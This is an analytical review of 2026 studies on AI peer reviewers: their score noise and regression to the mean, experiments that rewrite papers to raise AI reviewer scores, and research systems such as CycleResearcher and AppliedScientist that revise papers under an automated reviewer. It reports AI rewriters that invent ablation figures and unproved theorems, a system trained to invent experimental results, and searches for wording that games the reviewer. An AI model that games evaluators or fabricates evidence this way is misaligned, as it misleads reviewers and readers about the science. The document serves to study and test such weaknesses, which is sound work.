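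Changing the prompt could also change which papers seemed to benefit. The strict protocol lowered ratings by 1.36 points on average but largely preserved the order of the papers. Papers' average ratings across their 12 basic rewrites had a rank correlation of 0.862 between protocols. The correlation for rewrite effects was only 0.081, even though the same model reviewed the same rewrites under both protocols. GPT-5.5 was the most consistent reviewer, with correlations of 0.946 for ratings and 0.234 for effects.

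Comparing 0.862 with 0.081 somewhat exaggerates the difference. Averaging 12 rewrites removes much of the noise from a paper's rating, but all 12 changes are measured from the same original, which usually had only one reading. If that reading was unusually harsh, all 12 rewrites look like improvements, and averaging them does not remove that error. More readings of the originals would probably raise the 0.081, though it is unclear from the study by how much.

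### Low scores rise and high scores fall

Noise in the first reading also means that low scores tend to rise on a second reading and high scores tend to fall, an effect called regression to the mean. In the variance example, papers that score 2 points below average on a first reading are, on average, only 1.6 points below average in quality, because part of the low score was bad luck. A second reading of the same text would score them 0.4 points higher on average.

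The rhetoric study found a pattern like this. Across all joint rewrites, ratings rose by 1.42 points when the reviewer had given the original 1 to 3, and fell by 0.88 when it had given 8 to 10. The changes also differed between reviewers, roughly in line with how generous each one was. For GPT-5.5's joint rewrites under the standard protocol, they were:

| Reviewer | Reviewer's average rating | Original scored 4–5 | Original scored 6–7 | Original scored 8–10 |
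|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.70 | +2.00* | +0.93 | −0.10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 6.98 | +0.91 | +0.96 | −0.79 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.37 | +0.64 | +0.31 | −0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.45 | +0.08 | −0.05 | −1.20* |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.97 | −0.22 | −0.18 | −2.00* |

*Fewer than five papers. The average ratings are for the 12 basic rewrites.

A score of 6 was low for Gemini but high for Sonnet. Papers that started with a 6 or 7 therefore tended to gain with Gemini and lose slightly with Sonnet, as they would if each reviewer's scores were moving back towards its own average.

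Li and colleagues say that regression to the mean and the limits of the scale may partly explain the pattern. The human ratings support this explanation. Average gains from joint rewriting were 0.28, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.20 points, from the lowest human ratings to the highest. They should fall steadily if rewriting really helped weak papers and harmed strong ones.

Regression to the mean can't explain the difference between the assertive and cautious versions, because both start from the same original with the same score. It also can't explain why Sonnet's ratings fell on average across all 120 papers, since Li and colleagues didn't choose the papers by their Sonnet scores.

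Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, found the same pattern after editing only the abstracts of 300 ICLR 2024 papers. They tried six kinds of edit: complicating the language, padding, overclaiming, reordering the argument, appealing to values such as safety, and stressing how difficult the research had been. Most of these edits slightly lowered the average score from most of the seven reviewers they tested, but the averages combined increases for some papers with decreases for others. When they padded the abstracts, Qwen3-32B raised its scores by 0.43 points for papers it had originally scored below its average and lowered them by 0.21 for the rest.

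Chen and colleagues switched off random sampling, so a reviewer should give the same text the same score every time. They argue that this removes regression to the mean caused by repeated random measurements, though they allow that ceiling and floor effects could produce the pattern. But a score can also depend on incidental details of wording. Yang and Wang's predictors involved no random sampling either, and an extra space still changed their scores. Any edit can replace wording that happened to raise or lower the score, so scores can still regress to the mean. A neutral paraphrase would be a useful control. If it raised low scores as much as the original edits did, the persuasive content of those edits would not be the cause.

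Chen and colleagues then built a tool to search for edits that raise the score. It adapts fuzzing, which tests software with many altered inputs to find failures. The tool edits an abstract, gets a new review, and uses the result to choose and adjust the next edit. It found score increases that a fixed set of edits had not produced.

Some of the extra successes would occur by chance, because a search makes several attempts. If each edit had an independent 20% chance of raising a paper's score, five attempts would raise the score at least once for 67% of papers. With sampling switched off, rescoring the same text would give the same score, so rescoring the winning edit could reveal a chance success only if the text were first changed in a small, harmless way.

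*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) also found that low scores were easier to raise. Its strongest combination of abstract rewrites raised ratings by at least 1.25 points on average for papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected. Regression to the mean may explain part of that gain too.

A developer can largely avoid this problem by having the reviewer score each original twice. The developer can then use the first score to choose which papers to revise and the second as the baseline for measuring the change.

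### Coarse and compressed scales

Rounding can make reviewers disagree about whether a revision helped, even when it raises their unrounded scores equally. Suppose revising each paper raises two reviewers' unrounded scores by 0.3 points, but they report scores on ICLR's 2026 scale, which has steps of two points. If the unrounded scores are spread evenly between steps, each reviewer's reported score rises on 15% of papers. If the two reviewers' positions between steps are also independent, the reported changes are uncorrelated, and both scores rise on about 2% of papers, only one rises on 26%, and neither changes on 72%.

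A coarse score can stay the same even after a major change to a paper. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), two Claude models gave most papers 4 out of 10, and removing the experiments barely changed the scores. The researchers therefore switched to a percentile scale from 0 to 100. When judges were also shown an original paper beside a version with five wrong numbers, they chose the original in 88% to 94% of pairs.

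Side-by-side comparison can therefore detect differences that separate scores miss. It is also easier, because the judge can see which numbers differ. A reviewer that reads only one version has to notice that a number is wrong without seeing the right one.

Some models use only part of the scale. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty recent models review ICLR 2027 submissions on that conference's four-level scale. The models gave a 1 or a 4 in 2 of 475 reviews, compared with 12 of 72 for human reviewers. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave a 2 to 23 of the 24 papers in the main sample. A system's revision of one of those papers would change the score only if it was good enough to earn a 3 or bad enough to earn a 1.

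The models had more information than their ratings showed. Guo also asked them to estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions. On ICLR 2026 papers with known decisions, the ratings from GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra separated accepted from rejected papers no better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.49 and 0.51. Their percentile estimates reached AUCs of 0.66 and 0.72. Recalibrating the ratings could not have recovered this information, because papers that shared a rating would still share one afterwards.

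### Repeat-run noise

The Auckland study also measured how often reviewers repeat their own scores. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports nearly 14,000 reviews of 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026, with ten reviews of each paper under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave 56.5% of the papers the same score all ten times. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

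Even if each review had just a 5.5% chance of departing from the paper's usual score, only about 57% of papers would get the same score ten times in a row. Repeat-run noise of this size has little effect on a ranking of very different papers, but it matters more for revisions, because an occasional one-point jump is larger than most of the average effects in the rhetoric study.

Noise varies widely between models. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, two reviews of the same paper by the same language model differed by 0.12 to 0.81 points on average. If the noise is normally distributed, its standard deviation σ is the average difference divided by 1.13, or about 0.11 to 0.72 points. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.28 for the reviewers it tested.

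These figures give a rough idea of how many readings a developer needs. With k readings of each version, the noise in the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/k). For a gain of g to be twice that size,

k = 8σ² / g²

For a gain of 0.3 points, the developer needs about 7 readings of each version if σ is 0.28, and about 46 if it is 0.72. Even then, the readings show only that this reviewer's score rose, and another reviewer's score may not have.

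Rubric-based reviewers can give inconsistent overall grades even if they score each criterion consistently. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents working on open scientific problems, a judge checks a list of requirements. A submission passes a stage only if it meets all of that stage's requirements, so one changed verdict can change the grade. Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on individual requirements (94.9% against 89.7% on the rubric specific to each research direction), but it gave the same overall grade in all four runs to 57.7% of submissions, while GPT-6 Astra did so for 86.5%.

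GPT-6 Astra was consistent partly because it was strict. It passed no submission through the first two stages, so its verdicts on later stages could not vary. Because it rejected every submission, its verdicts can't show whether a revision helped.

### Model updates

An update to the reviewing model can change a paper's score more than a revision does. Guo compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5 on 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 60. The share of papers rated 3 or 4, the accept side of the scale, fell by 52 percentage points between the Opus versions and by 53 between the Gemini versions. Noise between repeat runs was too small to explain these falls, since at most five of the 24 papers in the main sample moved onto or off the accept side when Guo ran the same version twice.

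The update changed the rankings much less than the ratings. On a separate set of 57 papers, the percentile estimates of Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 correlated at 0.73, while the shares of papers they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 or 0.94, so the update reordered some papers as well as lowering their ratings.

Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 still differed in strictness when given a better prompt. Guo told both models that the conference accepts about 30% of papers and that they should rate roughly the top 30% a 3 or 4, but Opus 4.6 put 92% of papers on the accept side and Opus 5.5 put 12% there.

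Much of the drop came from what the newer versions wrote in their reviews. Guo removed the scores and recommendations from each version's critiques and had both versions rate them without seeing the papers. Replacing the older version's critique with the newer one's lowered the accept share by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. When Guo had the Opus critiques rewritten in neutral language, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, and those from Opus 4.6 listed 12. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these lists against 30 papers and judged that the text supported 83% of the weaknesses from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. The newer version therefore appears to have found many more real weaknesses, though the check doesn't show how serious they were.

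If a provider updates the model between two rounds of revision, a better draft may get a lower score. Developers should keep the model version fixed or have the new version rescore the old draft. Rescoring removes the difference in overall strictness, but the new version may still respond differently to the revision. Guo's correlation of 0.73 can't rule this out, because it comes from different papers, not successive drafts of the same one.

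## Experiments that rewrite papers without changing the science

A revision can raise a paper's score by improving the research or by changing how the paper presents it. In 2026, several groups tried to isolate the effect of presentation by rewriting papers without changing the methods or results. Li and colleagues' study of rhetoric was one such experiment. Five others differ mainly in how much the rewriter learns from the reviewer and whether the researchers discard versions that score badly.

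### One rewrite and no second attempt

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, an ICML 2026 position paper, tests the simplest case, a single rewrite. The researchers had an AI reviewer score 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers, gave each paper and its review to a language model to rewrite, and then had the new version scored. They tested 24 conditions, combining four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Each rewrite cost about $0.25.

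Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and every reviewer raised more scores than it lowered. The two GPT reviewers tended to give larger gains than Claude. The researchers chose the papers at random and accepted whatever the rewriter produced, so neither regression to the mean nor selection should inflate the average.

The rewrites may have changed more than the presentation. The researchers prompted the rewriter to address every weakness in the review, including missing content, although it could not run experiments. When they inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point, most changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained an ablation with invented accuracy figures and another a theorem without a proof. These five papers all had large gains, so they don't show how common such additions were among all 60. An unknown part of the 0.45 points may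 therefore have come from made-up content.

*Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) controlled the rewriting more tightly. The researchers sampled 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one in four styles. One style was confident, one was hedged, and two imitated differences that linguists have found between native and non-native academic English, without adding grammatical errors. The researchers gave the model no reviews and kept every rewrite.

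All six reviewing models preferred the confident version to the hedged one, scoring it higher 1.3 to 7 times as often as they scored it lower. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21% of papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged version. Native and non-native styles made no significant difference to any model's overall ratings. The models could tell the two styles apart, though. When the researchers told them to give substantial weight to linguistic style, four of the six significantly preferred the native style.

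The comparison with the original papers changes how these results look:

| Reviewer | Original | Confident | Hedged | Native style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 4.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 8.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 6.2 |

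Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, while Sonnet and Gemini scored them significantly lower. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions lower. The originals contained 1.5 hedging words per 1,000, close to the 0.8 in the confident versions and far below the 13.6 in the hedged ones, so the study mostly measured a penalty for very heavy hedging. Follow-up edits support this reading. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores from all three reviewers tested, while removing words that stress certainty significantly lowered only Sonnet's scores.

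Milder hedging may not lower scores. The single rewrites in the position paper added a net of about 23 hedging words per paper, and scores still rose.

Gemini rated the confident and native-style versions about half a point below the originals, so rewriting a paper seems to have lowered its score even when the new style was not hedged. Comparing two rewrites largely avoids this problem.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues automatically checked whether the rewrites preserved the original content. A model that measures factual consistency gave the rewrites average scores of 0.895 to 0.982 out of 1, with the hedged versions lowest. Between 57% and 80% of sentences were identical to the originals. These checks suggest that the rewriter did not change the experiments, but hedging weakens a paper's claims even when the evidence is the same, as when "the method improves accuracy" becomes "the method may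 improve accuracy".

### Searching for the version that scores best

The largest gains come from systems that try several versions and keep the best. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* tested this on more than 500 unpublished preprints. An AI agent could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. It could rephrase the methods and the analysis of results, but it could not change the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs.

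The agent worked for up to eight rounds. In each round it read three reviews of the paper, edited the text and obtained three new reviews. It kept the edited version only if that version beat the previous best on a combination of the average score and a separate judge's comparison of the reviews.

Scores rose by 1.21 points on average, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. The average gain was 1.47 points with Claude Sonnet 4, 1.24 with Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 with GPT-5-mini. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. Papers with concrete experimental gaps, such as results on a single dataset, levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5, so missing experiments still affected the scores.

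The researchers do not say whether they rescored the winning versions, so selection may have inflated the gain, though noise between repeat runs can explain only a little of it. For Sonnet 4, the noisiest of the three reviewers, the average of three readings has a standard deviation of about 0.16 points. If all the versions were equally good, the best of eight such averages would be too high by about 0.23 points, compared with a gain of 1.47.

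A lucky choice of words is harder to rule out, but the researchers also had each model review papers that the agent had edited for a different model. On this subset of papers, the average gain was 1.42 points with the original reviewer and 0.88, about three-fifths as much, with the others. The gain with the other reviewers ranged from 0.13 to 1.93 points depending on the pair of models.

Three people also compared the original and edited versions of 30 papers without knowing which was which. Their judgements of whether the content matched met the researchers' threshold for preservation on 20 papers. On a scale from 0 (materially different) to 2 (the same), the experimental setup averaged 1.93 but the main claims only 0.97. The researchers attribute the low score for claims to narrative framing and conclude that the scientific content did not change. That conclusion is reasonable for the experiments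 but not for the claims, because rating a paper's soundness requires judging whether the evidence supports its claims.

*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, from researchers mostly at the University of Oxford, changed far less text, rewording only the abstract, or about 3.5% of each paper. The main test used 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI. The researchers tried three kinds of rewording: a faithful paraphrase, a new abstract based on a summary of the paper, and an exaggerated version. For each kind, a program usually tried 20 candidates and kept the one with the best average rating. The researchers then compared eight reviews of the original paper with eight of the reworded one. The search took about five minutes and cost $1 per paper.

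The study's headline gains are 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. These cover only the roughly 38% of papers for which at least one of the three rewordings raised the rating by a statistically significant amount. If the other papers' ratings did not change on average, the gain across all papers would be about 0.50 points with Gemini and 0.33 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

The 38% is well above what chance would produce, since three tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, would give a false success for at most 15% of papers. The study also reports that the best of the three rewordings raised the rating of more than 60% of papers by some amount, but this is much weaker evidence. If rewording had no effect, each of the four versions would be equally likely to score highest, so picking the rewording with the highest final rating could show an increase for up to 75% of papers.

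Rewording worked less often on 20 published *Nature Communications* papers, which were about twice as long. When the researchers replaced only the abstracts, using new ones based on a summary, they had significant successes on four papers (20%) with Gemini and one (5%) with GPT-5.4 Mini. Chance alone would produce about one success.

The researchers define an acceptable rewording as one that would leave human reviewers' scores about the same, but they did not have people score any of the papers. A language model checked that each paraphrase kept the abstract's meaning. The researchers deliberately made the exaggerated abstracts less faithful to the papers.

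### Ten rounds of editing, with a control

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had the same reviewer score unedited papers again, a control that the other studies lack. They used 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main conferences on language processing and rates papers from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. For ten rounds, a single open model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed each paper, edited it in response and checked the edits. Each round started from the latest version, even if its score had fallen.

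| Editing allowed | Score rose | No change | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Prompt adapted from the position paper | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Any edit, including fabrication | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Scores rose for 36% of papers after cosmetic editing, but also for 27% of papers without any editing. The effect of editing is statistically significant but small, at 0.2 standard deviations.

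Hatzel and colleagues adapted a prompt from the position paper, removing the instructions that could lead to more than cosmetic changes. The adapted prompt had no significant effect at their strict threshold. Added content may therefore explain part of the gain reported in the position paper, though the two studies also used different papers, reviewers and scales.

Allowing the model to fabricate evidence helped less than one might expect. The model mostly added methodological detail and rarely invented results. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that safety training limited what it fabricated, or that its additions created inconsistencies that the reviewer penalised. Their automated check confirmed that each edit was of a permitted type and matched the text it replaced, but didn't test whether the edits preserved the paper's meaning.

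### Why the gains differ

The headline figures measure different things. Some are averages over all papers, one covers only successes, and another is the share of papers whose scores rose.

| Study | Guidance from the reviewer | Version that counts | Result across all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | None | The only confident rewrite | −0.55 to +0.12 points against the original |
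| *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* | One review | The only rewrite | +0.45 points |
| Hatzel and colleagues | Ten rounds of reviews | The last | 36% rose, 22% fell |
| *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* | Scores for about 20 candidates of each kind | The best | About +0.3 to +0.5 points, if the failures average zero |
| *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* | Up to eight rounds of reviews | The best | +1.21 points |

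*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* provides the clearest evidence on what drives the gains, comparing four methods on the same papers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, a single rewrite raised scores by 0.33 points, a search over abstracts alone by 0.46, eight rounds of general revision to the whole paper by 0.90, and the full system by 1.53. The order was the same with Sonnet 4.5, but the gains were smaller, from 0.25 to 1.02. Making repeated attempts and rewriting more of the text therefore both seem to help. The full system also chose its edits according to the reviewers' complaints and discarded failed ones, but the comparison can't show how much each of these two features contributed.

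Discarding failed edits probably explains much of the contrast with *Review Arcade*, where a bad edit in round nine carried over into round ten. The reviewing model also matters, since the same kind of editing raised scores 50% more with Sonnet 4 than with GPT-5-mini.

Weaker papers tend to gain more. Rewording the abstract succeeded for more than half of the papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected, but for fewer than 30% of the borderline ones. Regression to the mean may again contribute, but it is less likely to explain the results of *Review Arcade*, which grouped papers by the conference's decision rather than the AI reviewer's score. In that study, 42% of scores for rejected papers rose after cosmetic editing, compared with 26% in the control. For accepted papers, the figures were 33% and 28%.

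### When better presentation counts as gaming

A higher score for unchanged experiments is not necessarily gaming, because a rewrite can improve a paper by making it clearer or by narrowing an overstated claim. Deleting an admission that the evidence is weak makes the paper worse. The system in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* could make both helpful and harmful edits, and its average gain does not show how much came from each.

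The ratings for individual criteria give some evidence of gaming. When the reworded abstracts succeeded, ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than ratings for presentation. In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' study, all six reviewers rated the confident versions higher than the hedged ones on soundness, significance and evidence, but only three rated them higher on clarity.

Better writing can legitimately raise a soundness rating, because it can help a reviewer understand why a method works. This explains the penalty on hedging less convincingly. A weaker claim needs less evidence, so the hedged versions should have scored at least as well on evidence. However, a human reviewer might also take constant hedging as a sign that the authors doubt their results.

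*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* gives a more convincing example, a paper whose score rose from 3 to 6 without new experiments. The first review criticised the paper for using only two datasets. The edited version described the same two datasets as complementary, and the next review praised them as complementary and softened the criticism. The researchers argue that the reviewer mistook the appearance of addressing a problem for solving it.

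Their broader results fit this account. Edits that changed how a reader would interpret the work succeeded more often than edits that polished its prose or tables. In about 16% of the rounds where the score rose, criticism of the paper's weaknesses became harsher, but more noticeable strengths apparently outweighed it.

The Oxford researchers tried to rule out better writing as the cause of the gains by measuring how predictable the abstracts were to GPT-2 XL, an old language model. The new abstracts based on summaries were slightly less predictable than the originals, and the other two kinds were about as predictable as the originals. The researchers conclude that readability was not the cause. But predictability is a poor measure of clarity, because a specific and informative abstract can be harder to predict than a vague one.

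None of the five studies had people score both versions of a paper blind. In the presentation-only study, people compared content but did not rate quality. The position paper's researchers inspected five papers themselves, and the other three studies relied on automated checks. Hatzel and colleagues call for human reviews of original and edited papers, which they describe as the best experiment for measuring the effect of gaming.

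Such an experiment would be feasible. Suppose human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and two ratings of the same paper correlate at 0.15, as in the first round at ICLR 2025. If one person reads the original and another reads the rewrite, about 150 papers would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.45 points. At three hours per review, the 300 reviews would take about 900 hours. Detecting a gain of 1.21 points would take about 20 papers.

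If automated scores rose while human scores stayed flat, that would be strong evidence of gaming. If both rose, the rewrite might be better, or it might have misled both kinds of reviewer. Researchers should therefore also ask experts whether each version's claims match its evidence.

### Human reviewers and presentation

A common reply is that human reviewers are also influenced by how a paper is presented. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite an experiment by Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), which found preliminary evidence that reviewers rate the same abstract lower when its English seems non-native. They also cite an observational study by Saposnik and colleagues (2014), which found that the journal *Stroke* accepted a lower share of submissions from non-English-speaking countries after adjustment for other factors. The AI reviewers showed no significant preference of this kind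 in their overall ratings. They may be fairer than people in this respect, although the studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

The position paper answers that human biases are spread across many people and partly cancel out, while AI reviewers share the same biases, so one rewriting method can work on many reviewers. The gains in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* that carried over to other models support this argument. But the gains from Yang and Wang's paragraph edits did not carry over from one acceptance predictor to another, so the argument does not hold for every edit.

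A more important difference is that an author can test dozens of abstracts on an automated reviewer in a few minutes, but can't ask a conference's human reviewers to read dozens of drafts before submission. Even if a single rewrite impressed people and AI reviewers equally, authors could run this kind of search only on the AI reviewer. A larger budget may also help. On one paper where the normal search had worked poorly, the Oxford researchers spent about 17 times as much and gained roughly another point.

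The position paper also raises two objections to the argument that automated rewriting simply improves papers. Authors are responsible for anything the rewriter invents, and widespread rewriting could make papers more alike. The average similarity of the 60 papers' abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after rewriting.

Its researchers conclude that current AI systems should not produce paper reviews. Before conferences use AI anywhere in peer review, the researchers want them to test it against ordinary rewriting as well as hidden instructions, check its error rate, and publish its prompts and model versions. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* recommends a similar test and proposes that AI reviewers score the science before they judge the writing. It warns that no filter can reliably detect misleading presentation, because the same edit can clarify one paper and oversell another.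 The Oxford researchers ask for robustness tests and careful human oversight. Macharla Vasu and colleagues ask for stress tests that cover review arguments as well as scores. Hatzel and colleagues urge caution but expect AI assistance to reduce reviewers' workload.

These experiments support testing automated reviewers against rewrites more strongly than they support banning them. Organisers need to know whether a $1 rewrite can raise a score by a point, even if part of that gain reflects clearer writing. Vulnerability to rewriting would justify a ban only if human reviewers were less vulnerable to the same rewrites, which these experiments did not measure.

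## Research systems that revise papers under an automated reviewer

The rewriting experiments kept the research fixed, so any gain in score had to come from the text. Some automated research systems also use a reviewer's scores or comments to decide what to write about, which experiments to run and when to stop, so the research itself can improve. This makes a rising score more believable but harder to interpret, because both better experiments and prose better tailored to the reviewer can contribute to it.

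### CycleResearcher: from review scores to training data

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind, which used two models and ran no experiments. They trained CycleReviewer on the reviews of about 4,200 ICLR 2024 papers to write several reviews of a paper, from the harshest to the most generous, and average their ratings. They trained CycleResearcher on about 12,700 accepted machine learning papers to write a whole paper from a list of references and their abstracts.

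The next stage of training used the reviewer's scores. CycleResearcher wrote three papers from each reference list, CycleReviewer scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring papers formed a preference pair. Training then adjusted CycleResearcher to reduce this loss:

−log σ[(β/|w|) log π(w) − (β/|l|) log π(l) − γ]

Here w is the higher-scoring paper and l the lower-scoring one. π(w) is the probability that CycleResearcher writes w, |w| is the paper's length, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets the scale, and γ sets how large a lead w should have over l. The loss shrinks as the model becomes more likely, relative to length, to write w than l. A second term trains the model directly on w, which prevents repetitive text. After each round, the updated model wrote new papers and the process repeated.

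The loss depends on which paper scored higher, but not on the size of the gap. If three papers score 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5, the model learns from the lowest and highest as if they had scored 4 and 7, so a small error by the reviewer can change which paper it learns to prefer.

To save time, Weng and colleagues had the model invent its experimental results. Training could still improve the model's ideas and experimental designs, but it never penalised invented results that a real experiment would have contradicted.

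Training on the preference pairs raised the average score by only 0.24 points, from 5.12 to 5.36. Picking the best of 100 papers raised it to 7.02. Three experts in language processing then scored papers picked this way, along with papers from the 2024 AI Scientist.

| Papers | CycleReviewer's average | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| CycleResearcher, one draft | 5.36 | not scored |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
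| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.4 |

CycleReviewer scored the selected papers 1.3 points above accepted papers, while human reviewers scored them 1.6 points below. The human scores come from two groups: ICLR's own reviewers rated the accepted papers, and three experts who were told to look for flaws rated the selected ones. CycleReviewer's average for accepted papers also comes from a different sample than the human average. But the experts would have to be 1.6 points stricter than ICLR's reviewers just to make the two groups of papers equal.

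CycleReviewer's scores exceeded the experts' by 2.2 points for the selected papers and by 0.7 for the AI Scientist's papers, which CycleReviewer had not selected. The 1.5-point difference between these gaps is close to the 1.7 points that selection had added, which suggests that selection raised the experts' scores little. The experts didn't score unselected CycleResearcher papers, so nobody can check this directly.

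### AppliedScientist: five rounds with new experiments

*AppliedScientist*, a system from September 2026, can change the research as well as the text. The study uses 30 ICLR papers, 25 rejected and 5 borderline acceptances, all with public code that runs on a single GPU. An AI agent called the scientist receives a paper, its code and a review. It can search the literature, reproduce results, add baselines and ablations, run new experiments and rewrite the manuscript. It may not replace the paper's central contribution, and it records any criticism that would require this as unresolved.

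Each paper goes through five rounds, which take about nine hours and cost about $65. The scientist keeps all its earlier drafts, results and reviews, and it sees the score that its last draft received. The reviewer sees only the current draft, so an old score can't anchor the new one. The developers compared three kinds of guidance:

- **Human reviews first:** ICLR's original reviews guide the first round, and the AI reviewer guides the other four.
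- **AI reviews throughout:** the AI reviewer guides all five rounds.
- **Self-revision:** in every round, the scientist gets the same instruction to criticise and improve its own paper, and it sees no reviews.

When revision started with human reviews, the AI reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for each paper's best revision. All 30 papers had a best revision that scored at least 6, whereas only 12 of the originals did. Papers revised using only AI reviews finished at almost the same average, while self-revision raised scores much less.

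The developers also scored every draft from the first condition with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which served as a held-out reviewer. The average score rose from 5.50 to 6.15, again using each paper's best revision.

The scientist resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines, weak evidence or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea, meaning its novelty or significance. Some of this gap is inevitable because the scientist could not replace a paper's central contribution, but that rule also limits how many papers such a system can rescue. In a separate sample of 500 rejected ICLR papers, a language model attributed 35% of rejections to the idea and another 17% to both idea and execution.

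The reviewer's remaining objections to the ideas mostly had a basis. The developers checked 17 of them. Fourteen cited specific earlier work, and the developers found that all the cited papers existed and supported the objections. But in two cases the earlier work was a preprint of the paper under review. The developers counted those objections as valid, though most conferences would not.

In a sample review, the AI reviewer praises a paper for a correction that required more than rewording. The paper studies an attack in which a patch on an image makes a vision model fail, and it now separates the damage done by the attack from the damage done by covering a tenth of the image. Covering accounts for 30.4 percentage points of the 76.4% loss in image quality, and the attack accounts for the other 46.0.

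### How much of AppliedScientist's gain is real

The developers conclude that the gains are genuine and do not come from fitting the papers to one reviewer. The new experiments make this plausible. The Stanford reviewer's average score also rose from round to round, although the system never used its comments.

A higher score from a second reviewer doesn't show whether a revision improved the science or only the presentation. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, the edits changed no data, yet about three-fifths of the gain carried over to other reviewing models. AppliedScientist's gain with the Stanford reviewer is 56% of its gain with its own reviewer. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, partly because the Stanford reviewer's scores vary less than human ratings do. Still, purely presentational changes could have carried over about as well as AppliedScientist's revisions did.

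Both headline gains are also too large, because they compare one score for the original with the best of several scores for the revisions. Suppose a paper's five revisions are equally good and the reviewer's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of the five scores will average about 0.58 points above the true level, which is nearly as large as the Stanford gain of 0.65. With noise of 0.2 points, the excess would be only 0.23. Running the Stanford reviewer repeatedly on the same draft would measure its noise and help to show how much of the gain is real.

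This calculation assumes that the developers took the highest of Stanford's scores, which is the natural meaning of "the same best-revision aggregation". If they instead took Stanford's score for the draft that their own reviewer rated highest, most of this inflation would disappear from the Stanford figure but remain in their own reviewer's figure.

The developers published their own reviewer's scores for ten randomly chosen papers, which show how much the choice of version matters:

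| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.3 |
| Round 1 | 5.0 |
| Round 2 | 5.1 |
| Round 3 | 5.8 |
| Round 4 | 5.7 |
| Round 5 | 5.8 |
| Best revision of each paper | 6.6 |

The final drafts scored 0.5 points above the originals, and the highest-scoring drafts scored 1.3 points above. Some of the 0.8-point gap between them may be real, since a paper's drafts differ in quality. But scores for the same paper varied a lot between rounds. One paper scored 5, 5, 7, 4 and then 7.

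In this sample, the average score rose only after the AI reviewer's comments had replaced the human reviews as guidance. One would expect this if the scientist was learning what the reviewer scores highly, but with ten papers and scores this unstable, it could also be chance.

The Stanford reviewer never scored the self-revised papers, so the most useful comparison is missing. Guided papers beat self-revised ones when scored by the AI reviewer that guided them. That reviewer's comments may have helped the scientist do better research, or the scientist may have learned what the reviewer rewards. A similar lead under the Stanford reviewer would favour the first explanation, and the developers could test this without more revisions because the drafts already exist. No human experts rescored the papers either. The papers' execution probably improved, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

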